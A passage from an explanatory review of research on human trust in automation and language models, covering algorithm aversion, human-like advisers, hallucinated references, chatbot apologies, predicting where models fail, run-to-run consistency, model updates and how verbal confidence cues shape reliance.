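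A user who has seen a machine make one error, and nothing else, has to guess how good it is, and may reasonably guess low. A user who has seen the records of both the machine and a human can compare them, so high expectations of the machine cannot justify choosing the human when the machine's record is better. She might still prefer the human if she thinks people learn from their mistakes and algorithms don't, but she would need to expect quite a lot of learning to make up for the difference.

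Algorithm aversion is not a general rule, however. In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Logg's participants received advice without first watching the adviser make mistakes, while the aversion that Dietvorst's group found depended on seeing the algorithm perform. Both results fit a pattern in which trust starts high and falls steeply after errors, as one would expect from Dzindolet's account.

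An experiment's result can therefore depend on whether people get feedback. Users who rarely find out that an answer was wrong have little reason to become averse to the system, and are more likely to trust it too much than too little.

### Advisers that resemble people

If people forgive one another's mistakes more readily than a machine's, they might also be more forgiving of a machine that seems human. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments that tested this. People received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice became less reliable as each experiment went on. Trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the researchers called trust resilience. The effect was larger when uncertainty was greater. One might expect this, since people who cannot tell whether advice is wrong have to judge the adviser by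 something else.

The researchers also had the advisers give human-like, apologetic feedback after their failures, which largely erased the differences between them. The apology seems to have helped the computer in the same way that a human appearance had helped the others. If so, people may have been responding less to the adviser's appearance than to whether it behaved as a person would after letting someone down.

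Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) tried to replicate the finding in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, with 60 participants who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, said how much they trusted it, and gave a final answer. The four agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Each agent's reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and then to 0%. Trust declined somewhat differently from one agent to another, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

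Several differences might explain this. Every participant worked with all four agents, so anyone who had watched one become useless had good reason to expect the same of the next, whatever it looked like. If the 96 words were evenly divided, each agent also gave only six recommendations at each level of reliability, which left participants little time to form different levels of trust in different agents. People had also grown used to talking machines over the intervening eight years.

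In other ways, though, the vocabulary study gave resilience a good chance to appear. Guessing the meaning of an unknown foreign word is very uncertain, and uncertainty had magnified the original effect. Participants also met all the agents, which should have made the differences between them easier to see. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023; Troy Visser, not Ewart de Visser) gave each person only one aid, with either a robot's face or just a camera lens, and the two groups rated their aids as equally human-like. When 17 other people saw both pictures, they rated the face as far more human-like.

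The face made no difference to trust in Carter's experiment either, though this is weak evidence if people barely registered it as human. Carter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 25 earlier studies in which a human-like face explained only about 2% of the variation in trust. They also describe a study in which novices trusted robots more if the robots moved their heads like people, but only until they understood what the robots could do. These findings suggest that a human appearance has at most a small effect on trust, and that experience with the machine can remove that effect.

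### When resilience is overtrust

The advice in these experiments was getting worse, so users whose trust was resilient trusted the adviser more than it deserved. The first-order update used earlier for the pump shows how large this excess trust can become. Suppose trust starts at 100 and a user sees six answers at each level of reliability. After each answer, a quick learner's trust moves 30% of the way towards the adviser's current performance, while a resilient user's trust moves only 10%.

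| Reliability of the advice | Quick learner's trust after six answers | Resilient user's trust after six answers |
|---|---|---|
| 67.5% | 71 | 85 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 0% | 6 | 36 |

The quick learner's trust stays within about 6 points of the correct value. The resilient user is 17 or 18 points too trusting at the middle two levels, and 36 points too trusting when every answer is wrong.

As with the pump, resilient trust would help if the adviser had only been unlucky. It would also help a user with the perfect automation schema, who would otherwise abandon a good machine after one error. But a face or a friendly voice slows the loss of trust whether or not the adviser is getting worse, and gives the user no way to tell whether it is. To show that human-likeness improves calibration, an experimenter would need to include both advisers that are getting worse and advisers that are not, and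 test whether people come to trust the worsening ones less.

Carter's experiment shows that intonation can help people separate good advice from bad. Ninety-eight students classified ships seen through a simulated periscope, aided by a system called SAM that was right half the time. SAM always had a human voice, which was monotone for some students and rose and fell at random for others. For the rest, its pitch fell when SAM was right and rose, as in a question, on whichever part of the answer was wrong.

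Students found both livelier voices, the informative and the random, more human-like than the monotone, but only the informative voice made them better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. On a standard measure of discrimination, where zero means no ability to tell right advice from wrong, they scored 4.5 with the informative voice, about 2.1 with the monotone and 2.2 with the random voice. They also rated their trust in SAM at 5.4 with the informative voice, compared with 4.6 with the monotone.

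The result is less surprising than it first appears, because the rising tone marked every one of SAM's errors and the researchers had trained students to listen for it. No real system can identify its own errors so exactly. The comparison with the random voice is still a good one, because the two voices seemed about equally human and differed in whether their tone carried information, yet they had very different effects on calibration.

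### Made-up answers from language models

Language models sometimes make false but plausible statements, such as citing an article that nobody wrote. Researchers call these hallucinations. Unlike a pump fault, a hallucination looks like a correct answer, so a user who does not check it may never learn that it was false.

Users who do know about such errors often keep trusting the model. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025, using ChatGPT as the example. Of those who used language models, 68% said they had come across a hallucination. Asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight drop and 31% a large one.

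This does not look like widespread algorithm aversion. Nor does it show that half the users are overtrusting, since some had been sceptical from the start and had no reason to change their minds. Some of the large drops happened during the survey, when people who had never heard of hallucinations saw an example. One of them wrote that every answer they had ever received from AI now felt doubtful. So the 31% partly reflects people learning about a general weakness rather than catching an error themselves.

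Ryser and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust by adjusting it to the situation. Their survey cannot show that this trust was calibrated, because it did not measure how accurate the answers were. One participant reported trusting the information completely when errors are acceptable, but only 70 to 80% when it has to be correct. Higher stakes do not make an answer less accurate, so they should change how much people rely on it rather than how much they trust it.

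Participants' accounts of their own checking may also be unreliable. Thirty-eight per cent said they always verify what the model tells them, 51% said they sometimes do, and 11% said they never do. Yet some of those who said they check everything also admitted to accepting the model's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on such output without checking it. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but there is still reason to doubt the 38% figure.

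The type of error also matters. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people short conversations in which a fictional user called Alice catches a chatbot making a mistake. In one, the chatbot gets a reservation time wrong because of a time zone. In another, it suggests nursing or teaching to Alice, who likes solving problems, and she asks whether it would have said the same to a boy. In the third, it gives her a reference that does not exist. Participants said how angry each mistake would make them, whether they would stop using the chatbot, and whether they would trust its next answer.

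The three mistakes did not differ significantly in how angry people expected to be or whether they expected to stop using the chatbot. But people expected to trust the next answer less after the invented reference or the biased advice than after the wrong time. One possible reason is that an invented reference looks dishonest. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* distinguishes damage caused by incompetence from damage caused by a lack of integrity, and notes that a failure of competence can make people doubt integrity as well. A simpler explanation is that a time zone error has an obvious cause and probably affects only times, whereas a chatbot that invents one reference might invent anything.

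### Apologies and corrections

Chatbots apologize readily when users point out mistakes. Between people, an apology can reasonably restore trust because someone who regrets a mistake is likely to take more care in future. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists the parts an apology may have: a promise not to repeat the failure, regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness. It also cites experiments in which a machine's expression of regret helped trust recover.

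A machine's apology is weak evidence of how it will perform in future unless something in the machine has changed. In Ashktorab's study, though, about 14% of the comments on the invented reference and 10% of those on the wrong time expressed a belief that the AI could learn or improve. A chatbot's maker may well improve the next version, but an apology in one conversation is no evidence of that.

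According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a robot's apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate, and trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts at repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that no strategy fully restored trust in tests with repeated failures, though the robot may have failed again too soon for trust to recover. This helps calibration, because if apologies kept working, people could continue to trust a machine that kept failing.

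Researchers agree less about whether a machine should take the blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, and in which a denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment in which blaming external factors worked best. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a finding that human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, and machine-like agents by blaming their surroundings, which could reconcile these results. This finding gives designers uncomfortable advice, because it ignores where the fault actually lay.

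How much trust recovers after an error can also depend on what users believe about the machine's mind. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* describes a study in which 400 people worked online with a robot that loaded boxes in a warehouse and made three mistakes. Apologies and denials repaired trust better among people who thought the robot could have conscious experiences. Whether they thought it could act intentionally made no detectable difference.

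Ashktorab and colleagues also compared three styles of chatbot apology: a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that explained the cause, and one that focused on how the mistake might have affected Alice. Overall, people preferred the explanation and liked the bare apology least. For the biased career advice, they preferred the sympathetic version, and some saw the explanation, which blamed the training data, as an excuse. For the invented reference, they had no clear preference.

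That last result makes sense given the content of the explanation. The chatbot told Alice that it answers from patterns in its training data without checking in real time. This is candid, but it implies that the next reference may be invented too. A user who understood this should trust the chatbot's references less, even if she appreciated being told.

The study measured which apology people preferred, not how an apology affects reliance. Participants never saw a version without an apology, and they never had to decide whether to follow the chatbot's later advice. In every conversation, the chatbot's correction was right and Alice accepted it with thanks. She had caught the first invented reference by looking it up, but the story does not show her looking up the second.

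A user who catches a chatbot inventing a reference has good reason to doubt the replacement. Suppose the chatbot invents 5% of its references on well-studied topics and 65% on obscure ones, and three quarters of requests concern well-studied topics. Overall, it invents 20% of its references. Once it has invented one, however, there is an 81% chance that the topic is obscure and a 54% chance that a replacement on the same topic is also invented. A fluent apology does not change that figure, so a user who is reassured by it may stop checking when the answers have become less reliable. If the chatbot searches a library catalogue before offering the replacement, the new reference is more likely to be real, with or without an apology.

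## Predicting where a machine will fail

How much people gain from an imperfect machine depends partly on whether they can predict where it will fail. If a chatbot invents references mainly on obscure topics, a user who knows this can check references on those topics and accept the rest. The same number of invented references would be harder to deal with if they could appear on any topic.

### Faults that operators could learn

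Industrial controllers often failed in the same way under the same conditions. Lee and See cite a 1994 finding by Riley that people rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault. They also report that trust declines during a lasting fault until operators understand and learn to accommodate it. An operator who knows that a pump overshoots when the vat is nearly empty can take over then and otherwise leave the pump on automatic.

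Suppose two machines are each right 90% of the time, and their user is right 80% of the time on her own. One machine always fails on the same tenth of the jobs, so she does those herself and gets 98 in 100 right. The other fails at random, so unless she checks its answers, the best she can do is give it every job and get 90 right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) adopt the aviation and nuclear engineering principle that predictable failures are better than unpredictable ones, even if the unpredictable ones are rarer. But in this example, the machine that fails at random would be the better choice if it were right more than 98% of the time.

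Operators can also learn about a fault by being told. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, gave air traffic controllers a tool for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Masalonis warned one group about this beforehand, and those controllers appropriately trusted the tool less in the situations where it was less reliable.

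However, they did not perform better overall. They caught more of the real conflicts but also reported more that did not exist, so they had become more willing to report conflicts without getting better at recognizing them. They were also more likely to accept the tool's judgments without question, which was usually right. Perhaps knowing the exceptions made them more comfortable with the tool the rest of the time.

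*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports a clearer benefit. Participants labelled 30 items with the help of an AI system, and some also read descriptions of how it behaved. The descriptions improved performance with reviews and bird pictures. People's accuracy on these tasks also rose as they worked, by about 0.6 percentage points a round for reviews and 0.3 for bird pictures. With satellite images, the descriptions helped at first, but people who read them ended up about as accurate as people who had no AI.

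In both experiments, the researchers already knew where the machine was weak. The maker of a conflict detector can find its weak points by testing it on the one job it does. A language model has so many uses that nobody can list all its weak points, and users have to guess them from the answers they have seen.

### Generalizing from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this guess. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 sets of tasks that researchers use to test language models, in subjects from mathematics to law.

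For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's first answer was right. So people do not generalize at random, and they seem to share many of the same rules.

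BERT predicted that people would be more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would make them doubt the model's ability to answer chemistry questions, but a right answer would hardly change their view of that ability.

These rules can mislead people. Those who saw Llama-2 (70B) correctly answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that it could identify which of two actions was clearly wrong, but it could not. The model also solved a problem that required tracking which soccer players had swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical one.

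A more capable model can serve its users worse if they misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who works out that the first can do only arithmetic will use it only for that, and get every answer right. If she assumes the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

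They then tested whether this happens with real models, scoring eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their answers. When unwarranted trust and unwarranted doubt counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When unwarranted trust counted 99 times as much as unwarranted doubt, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the highest, 0.392.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. At the second setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that were wrong. The figures imply that people gave every model roughly a 60% chance on the questions it got wrong, and GPT-4 only a point or two more than Alpaca. That difference could be due to chance, since it rests on 500 sampled pairs per model and on BERT's estimates of what people would have believed. The more informative result is that people expected all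 eight models to succeed more often than not on questions the models failed. However, people had seen only one answer and did not know which model it came from.

### What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people assume a machine finds the same things difficult as they do. They tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school survey, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right and the average person 67%, but whether ChatGPT got a problem right had no relation to how hard people found it.

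Participants nevertheless expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems. For every 10 points of added difficulty, their estimate of its chances fell by about 3 points, about half as much as their estimate of another person's chances. Their estimates also fell more after they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and rose more after they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

A person might predict where a machine will fail from how well it does other tasks, as a teacher might judge a pupil. This works if ability is a single quantity. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

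Suppose, for example, that a user thinks any machine is equally likely to be strong or weak. She expects a strong machine to get 90% of hard questions and 99% of easy ones right, and a weak one to get 30% and 80% right. Her machine actually gets 90% of hard questions right but only 80% of easy ones. After seeing it answer ten hard questions correctly, she is almost certain it is strong and starts giving it easy ones. She expects it to get about 1% of these wrong, but it gets 20% wrong.

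| What she has seen | Accuracy she expects on hard questions | Accuracy she expects on easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 90% |
| Ten hard questions, all right | 90% | 99% |
| Also 10 easy questions, 2 wrong | 90% | 99% |
| Also 20 easy questions, 4 wrong | 85% | 97% |
| Also 30 easy questions, 6 wrong | 38% | 83% |
| The machine's true accuracy | 90% | 80% |

After ten right answers, she trusts the machine so much that she treats its first few errors on easy questions as flukes. When she finally changes her mind, she is nearly right about the easy questions but decides that the machine is also bad at hard ones, where it has made no mistakes. More evidence will not help her, because she can imagine only two kinds of machine, and this one behaves like neither. She will get even this far only if she notices the errors, which is unlikely if she never checks easy answers.

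Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar all-or-nothing pattern in an experiment where people gave mathematics problems to either a human or an AI. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while the human was right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. After 60 choices with feedback, participants assigned ten problems of each type. The best plan was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI, which would get an average of 14.4 of the 20 right, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone.

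When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it every problem and 55% chose the best plan. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", those figures were 15% and 73%. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people rely less on human difficulty to predict a machine's performance when the machine seems less human. A general drop in trust could have had the same effect, because people who trusted the AI slightly less would first stop using it on easy problems, where the human was better. Each group also had fewer than 60 people.

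Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed parents and expectant parents wrong answers that were equally useless but differed in how understandable the mistake was. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than an answer about baby food. Of those who saw the less understandable mistakes, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the less understandable mistakes were misleading because most of Dewey's answers were very useful.

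### Easy questions are not safe ones

Human difficulty is sometimes a useful guide to where a model will fail. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical text-editing tasks. In nearly every case, models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder. This seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, but the additions ran from 1 digit to 100, a much wider range than school mathematics. Apparent difficulty may predict success well across such a wide range but badly among problems that most adults could attempt.

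Even the best models made mistakes on very simple questions, and GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy questions. People could not make up for the errors by checking, because participants often accepted wrong answers when Zhou and colleagues asked them to judge the models' output. Errors were rare and easy to spot only for easy additions and many of the anagrams.

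So users can reasonably expect fewer errors on easy questions, but not zero. A refusal at least shows the user where the machine's ability ends, but the paper also found that newer models were much less likely to decline a question they could not answer, and gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

These models are now outdated, but late in 2024 Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer ones, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the examples were picked for their failures, they show that the problems still existed, but not how common they were. In at least one kind of work, the same things seem to be hard for people and machines. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports this for dilemmas in content moderation, the job of deciding which posts a website should remove.

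### The same question, asked again

Everything so far assumes that a machine able to answer a question will answer it every time. Rabanser and colleagues tested this on 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 research tasks, which required browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 customer service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times.

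One measure of a model's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a consistency of 0.64, and will succeed five times in a row on only about 59% of tasks. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail on any task.

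Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models, and the latest ones had not reliably improved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may be because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and does not always use the same one.

*Beyond accuracy*, published in July 2026, found the same problem in medical assessment. It ran twelve models three times each, and several were flawless on every run they completed but failed outright on another. It also cites a re-evaluation of leading models in which single-run rankings put at least one pair in a different order from the majority of three runs 83% of the time. A user who tries two chatbots once each and keeps the better one makes the same kind of comparison with much less data.

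An outright failure harms trust calibration less than a wrong answer that looks right, because the user can see the failure. Asking a factual question again can expose some of the less obvious errors, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. But answers that agree may both contain the same mistake.

### The same question in other words

A person who can add 3913 and 92 can do it however someone phrases the request. But Zhou and colleagues describe a model that failed at "Add 3913 and 92" and succeeded at "3913 + 92 =". They phrased each kind of question in 15 natural ways and found that models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to wording than earlier ones, though still somewhat sensitive at every level of difficulty.

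In 2026, agents' success still depended on how a task was worded. Rabanser and colleagues had another model reword each task in five ways, then divided the agents' success rate on the reworded tasks by their rate on the originals. Performance dropped much more for some models than for others, and the latest models were generally only modestly better. The same agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail at random, though one might have expected that to be harder.

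This ratio may understate what users experience. If rewording makes an agent fail at ten tasks it could do before and succeed at ten others, the ratio stays at 1, but anyone who relied on the first ten will notice. Users also rarely try a second wording, so they may conclude that a machine cannot do a job when a different request would have worked. Or they may find a phrase that works and give the new wording too much credit, when the old one would have worked on another attempt.

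### Updates

A pump's behaviour changes when a part wears out or someone repairs it, but a language model's can change overnight because its maker has replaced it. Even a better model can leave a user worse off for a while if it makes errors where the old one did not.

Suppose a model gets 20 of a user's 100 regular jobs wrong. She has learned which 20 and checks only those, so she catches every error. An update halves the errors to 10, of which four are among the old 20 and six are new. If she keeps checking the same 20 jobs, she will miss the six new errors, and 16 of her checks will be on correct work. More errors will then go uncaught than before the update, even though the model makes half as many.

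The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 could also mislead users. Zhou and colleagues found that many of the old mistakes on easy problems remained, though users who saw the new model solve harder ones had some reason to assume they were gone. Lee and See's point about temporal specificity, that trust can lag behind changes in capability, applies here. If users know that a language model has been updated, they can shorten the lag by retrying a few familiar tasks, including some that used to go wrong.

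### When suspicion goes out of date

Someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots fail at simple sums, and has distrusted them ever since, is also poorly calibrated. Suppose she thinks a model is right 80% of the time on a type of task, but the current version is right 97% of the time. If she is right 90% of the time, she will do the work herself and make seven more mistakes per 100 tasks than the model would have.

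There is good evidence that newer models have improved. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most recent ones broke customer service rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, much less often, and that their confidence matched their success rates better. The models' overall reliability score rose only slightly over the two years, but it includes things a user may not care about, such as whether an agent takes the same steps and uses the same amount of computing each time. Whether the agent reaches the same result counts for only a ninth of the score.

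Some apparent failures also come from mistakes in the tests. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original customer service test, 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, the models' accuracy improved significantly, and they looked less overconfident.

Some kinds of question leave few errors to predict. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, published in September 2026, found that current models answered nearly all of its multiple-choice questions correctly, whether new or already published, in both languages tested. It cautions that such a score is not the same as reliability in a clinic, where the possible answers are not listed.

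The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities and in areas where the science is still changing. A genetics student can learn this pattern, as an operator could learn a pump's fault, and check the machine's risk calculations while accepting most of its other answers. A second chatbot would be a poor check, because the different models tended to give the same wrong answers on the hardest questions.

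## Confidence expressed in words

If a machine indicated how likely each answer was to be right, it could warn users who can't tell from the topic where it will fail. Designers of older aids could show this likelihood separately from the advice, with a graded alarm, a light of varying brightness, or a percentage. A conversational system usually conveys confidence through its wording, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones.

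### Confidence on its own display

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a separate confidence display for an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half received continually updated information about its confidence.

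The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This fits Lee and See's idea of temporal specificity, because an overall figure does not help a pilot tell whether the current advice is good. But the benefit depends on how well the aid's confidence matches its accuracy. A display that showed high confidence when the advice was wrong would make things worse.

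A reading of 60% on a separate display also means the same thing whether the advice beside it is long or short, polite or curt. Someone using a chatbot has to infer its confidence from the same sentences that explain the advice and set the tone.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence calibration is the match between the confidence attached to answers and how often those answers are right. It differs from trust calibration, which concerns the user's attitude, but researchers can apply the same measures to both a model's confidence and a user's beliefs about the model.

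The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 60% to 70%, and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect. The measure counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so it doesn't show which of the two is the problem.

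Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, similar to what Lee and See call resolution. Its usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 45 out of 50 right on familiar topics and 25 out of 50 on obscure ones. The table shows four ways of assigning confidence to the same answers.

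| Confidence on familiar topics | Confidence on obscure topics | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.20 | 0.74 |

If a user has time to check only 50 answers, discrimination matters most. With either of the last two rows, she can check the 50 answers with the lower confidence and catch 25 of the 30 errors, compared with about 15 if she has to pick at random, as she does with either of the first two rows. Calibration matters for deciding whether to check at all. A user who believed the 85% in the last row might accept every answer on obscure topics, though half of them are wrong.

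### What people infer from an answer's text

A language model can have useful information about its own accuracy that never reaches the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information is lost. In the study, 301 people in the United States read answers with explanations from three models and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Each person saw 40 questions and had no access to the model's internal confidence.

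For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured internal confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". The table gives the results for ordinary explanations.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (mini version) |
|---|---|---|---|
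| Type of question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice | Short-answer trivia |
| Share of answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| AUC of the model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of people's estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was about 0.29, and it was almost the same for those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

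Some of this overconfidence may come from the study's design. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, which gave difficult questions more weight than they would normally have. Participants couldn't have known this, so someone with a fair idea of a model's usual accuracy would have looked too trusting. The choice of questions can't explain the poor discrimination, though, because AUC depends only on how people ranked the answers.

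#### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of three lengths, each beginning with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure" or a close variant. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

People's estimates followed the stated confidence closely, whichever model had produced the text. Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not help them recognize errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. The models could produce a plausible rationale for a wrong answer, and most participants didn't know enough about the subject to find the flaw.

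#### Matching the wording to the confidence

The researchers had assigned the statements of confidence without regard to the model's actual confidence. To find out what would happen if the two matched, they reanalysed only the judgements where the statement happened to fit the model's internal confidence, such as those where people had read "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. In these judgements, people's estimates were much better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

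Basing the model's wording on its internal confidence improved people's estimates. This follows almost directly from two earlier results, that people believed the wording and that the model's internal confidence was informative. Nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording always matched its confidence, so it is unclear whether people would pay more attention to the wording after learning that it was useful, or stop noticing it.

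Better estimates did not lead to better answers. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. A professional who can look up the answer would have more use for the warning.

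### First-person and impersonal hedges

The wording of a hedge may also matter. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. Some of its answers included a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but...", and others an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but...".

First-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This difference in significance does not establish that first-person hedges work better, because the two effects may not differ reliably from each other.

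A plausible reason for the difference, if it is real, is that the two phrases attribute the doubt to different sources. "It's not clear" could mean that the medical evidence is unsettled, in which case looking elsewhere won't help. "I'm not sure" means that the system is in doubt, so a user has more reason to consult another source. "I'm not sure" is also the more human-like phrase, yet here it made people rely on the machine less.

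### The same phrase from different machines

People also seem to interpret a phrase in light of the other phrases a system uses. Kaitlyn Zhou (not the Zhou of the previous section), Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a trivia game in *Rel-A.I.* Players saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and the start of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing them if it was wrong, or say they would look up the answer later, for no points.

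In one experiment, 50 people played with two agents that gave the same 20 moderately confident replies, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". Each agent also gave ten other replies, which were highly confident from one agent and very unsure from the other. Players relied on the confident agent's moderate replies 52% of the time and on the unsure agent's 57% of the time. "Pretty sure" seems to sound doubtful from a speaker who is usually certain and encouraging from one who usually isn't.

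The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's statistics imply. Its significance test apparently treats 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the data per agent as separate observations, which would make almost any difference look significant. Based on the roughly 1,000 actual judgements per agent, the difference is only a little more than two standard errors.

The phrases themselves had a much larger effect. Players relied on 95% of the highly confident replies and 10% of the very unsure ones. They also relied on moderately confident replies more often for mathematics (about 59% of the time) than for law (50%), perhaps because they think of computers as good at calculation.

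#### Across languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, applied the same approach to several languages. They first gave GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to include a phrase expressing confidence. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but the two Llama models' wording had no significant relation to their accuracy.

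The choice of phrases followed the habits of each language's speakers. In Japanese, where hedging is common, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak ones such as "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong.

Bilingual participants relied more on each kind of phrase, including hedges, in Japanese than in English, so Japanese speakers may be no safer. Participants relied on strong wording 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. If hedging is customary, a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt, and people appear to discount it.

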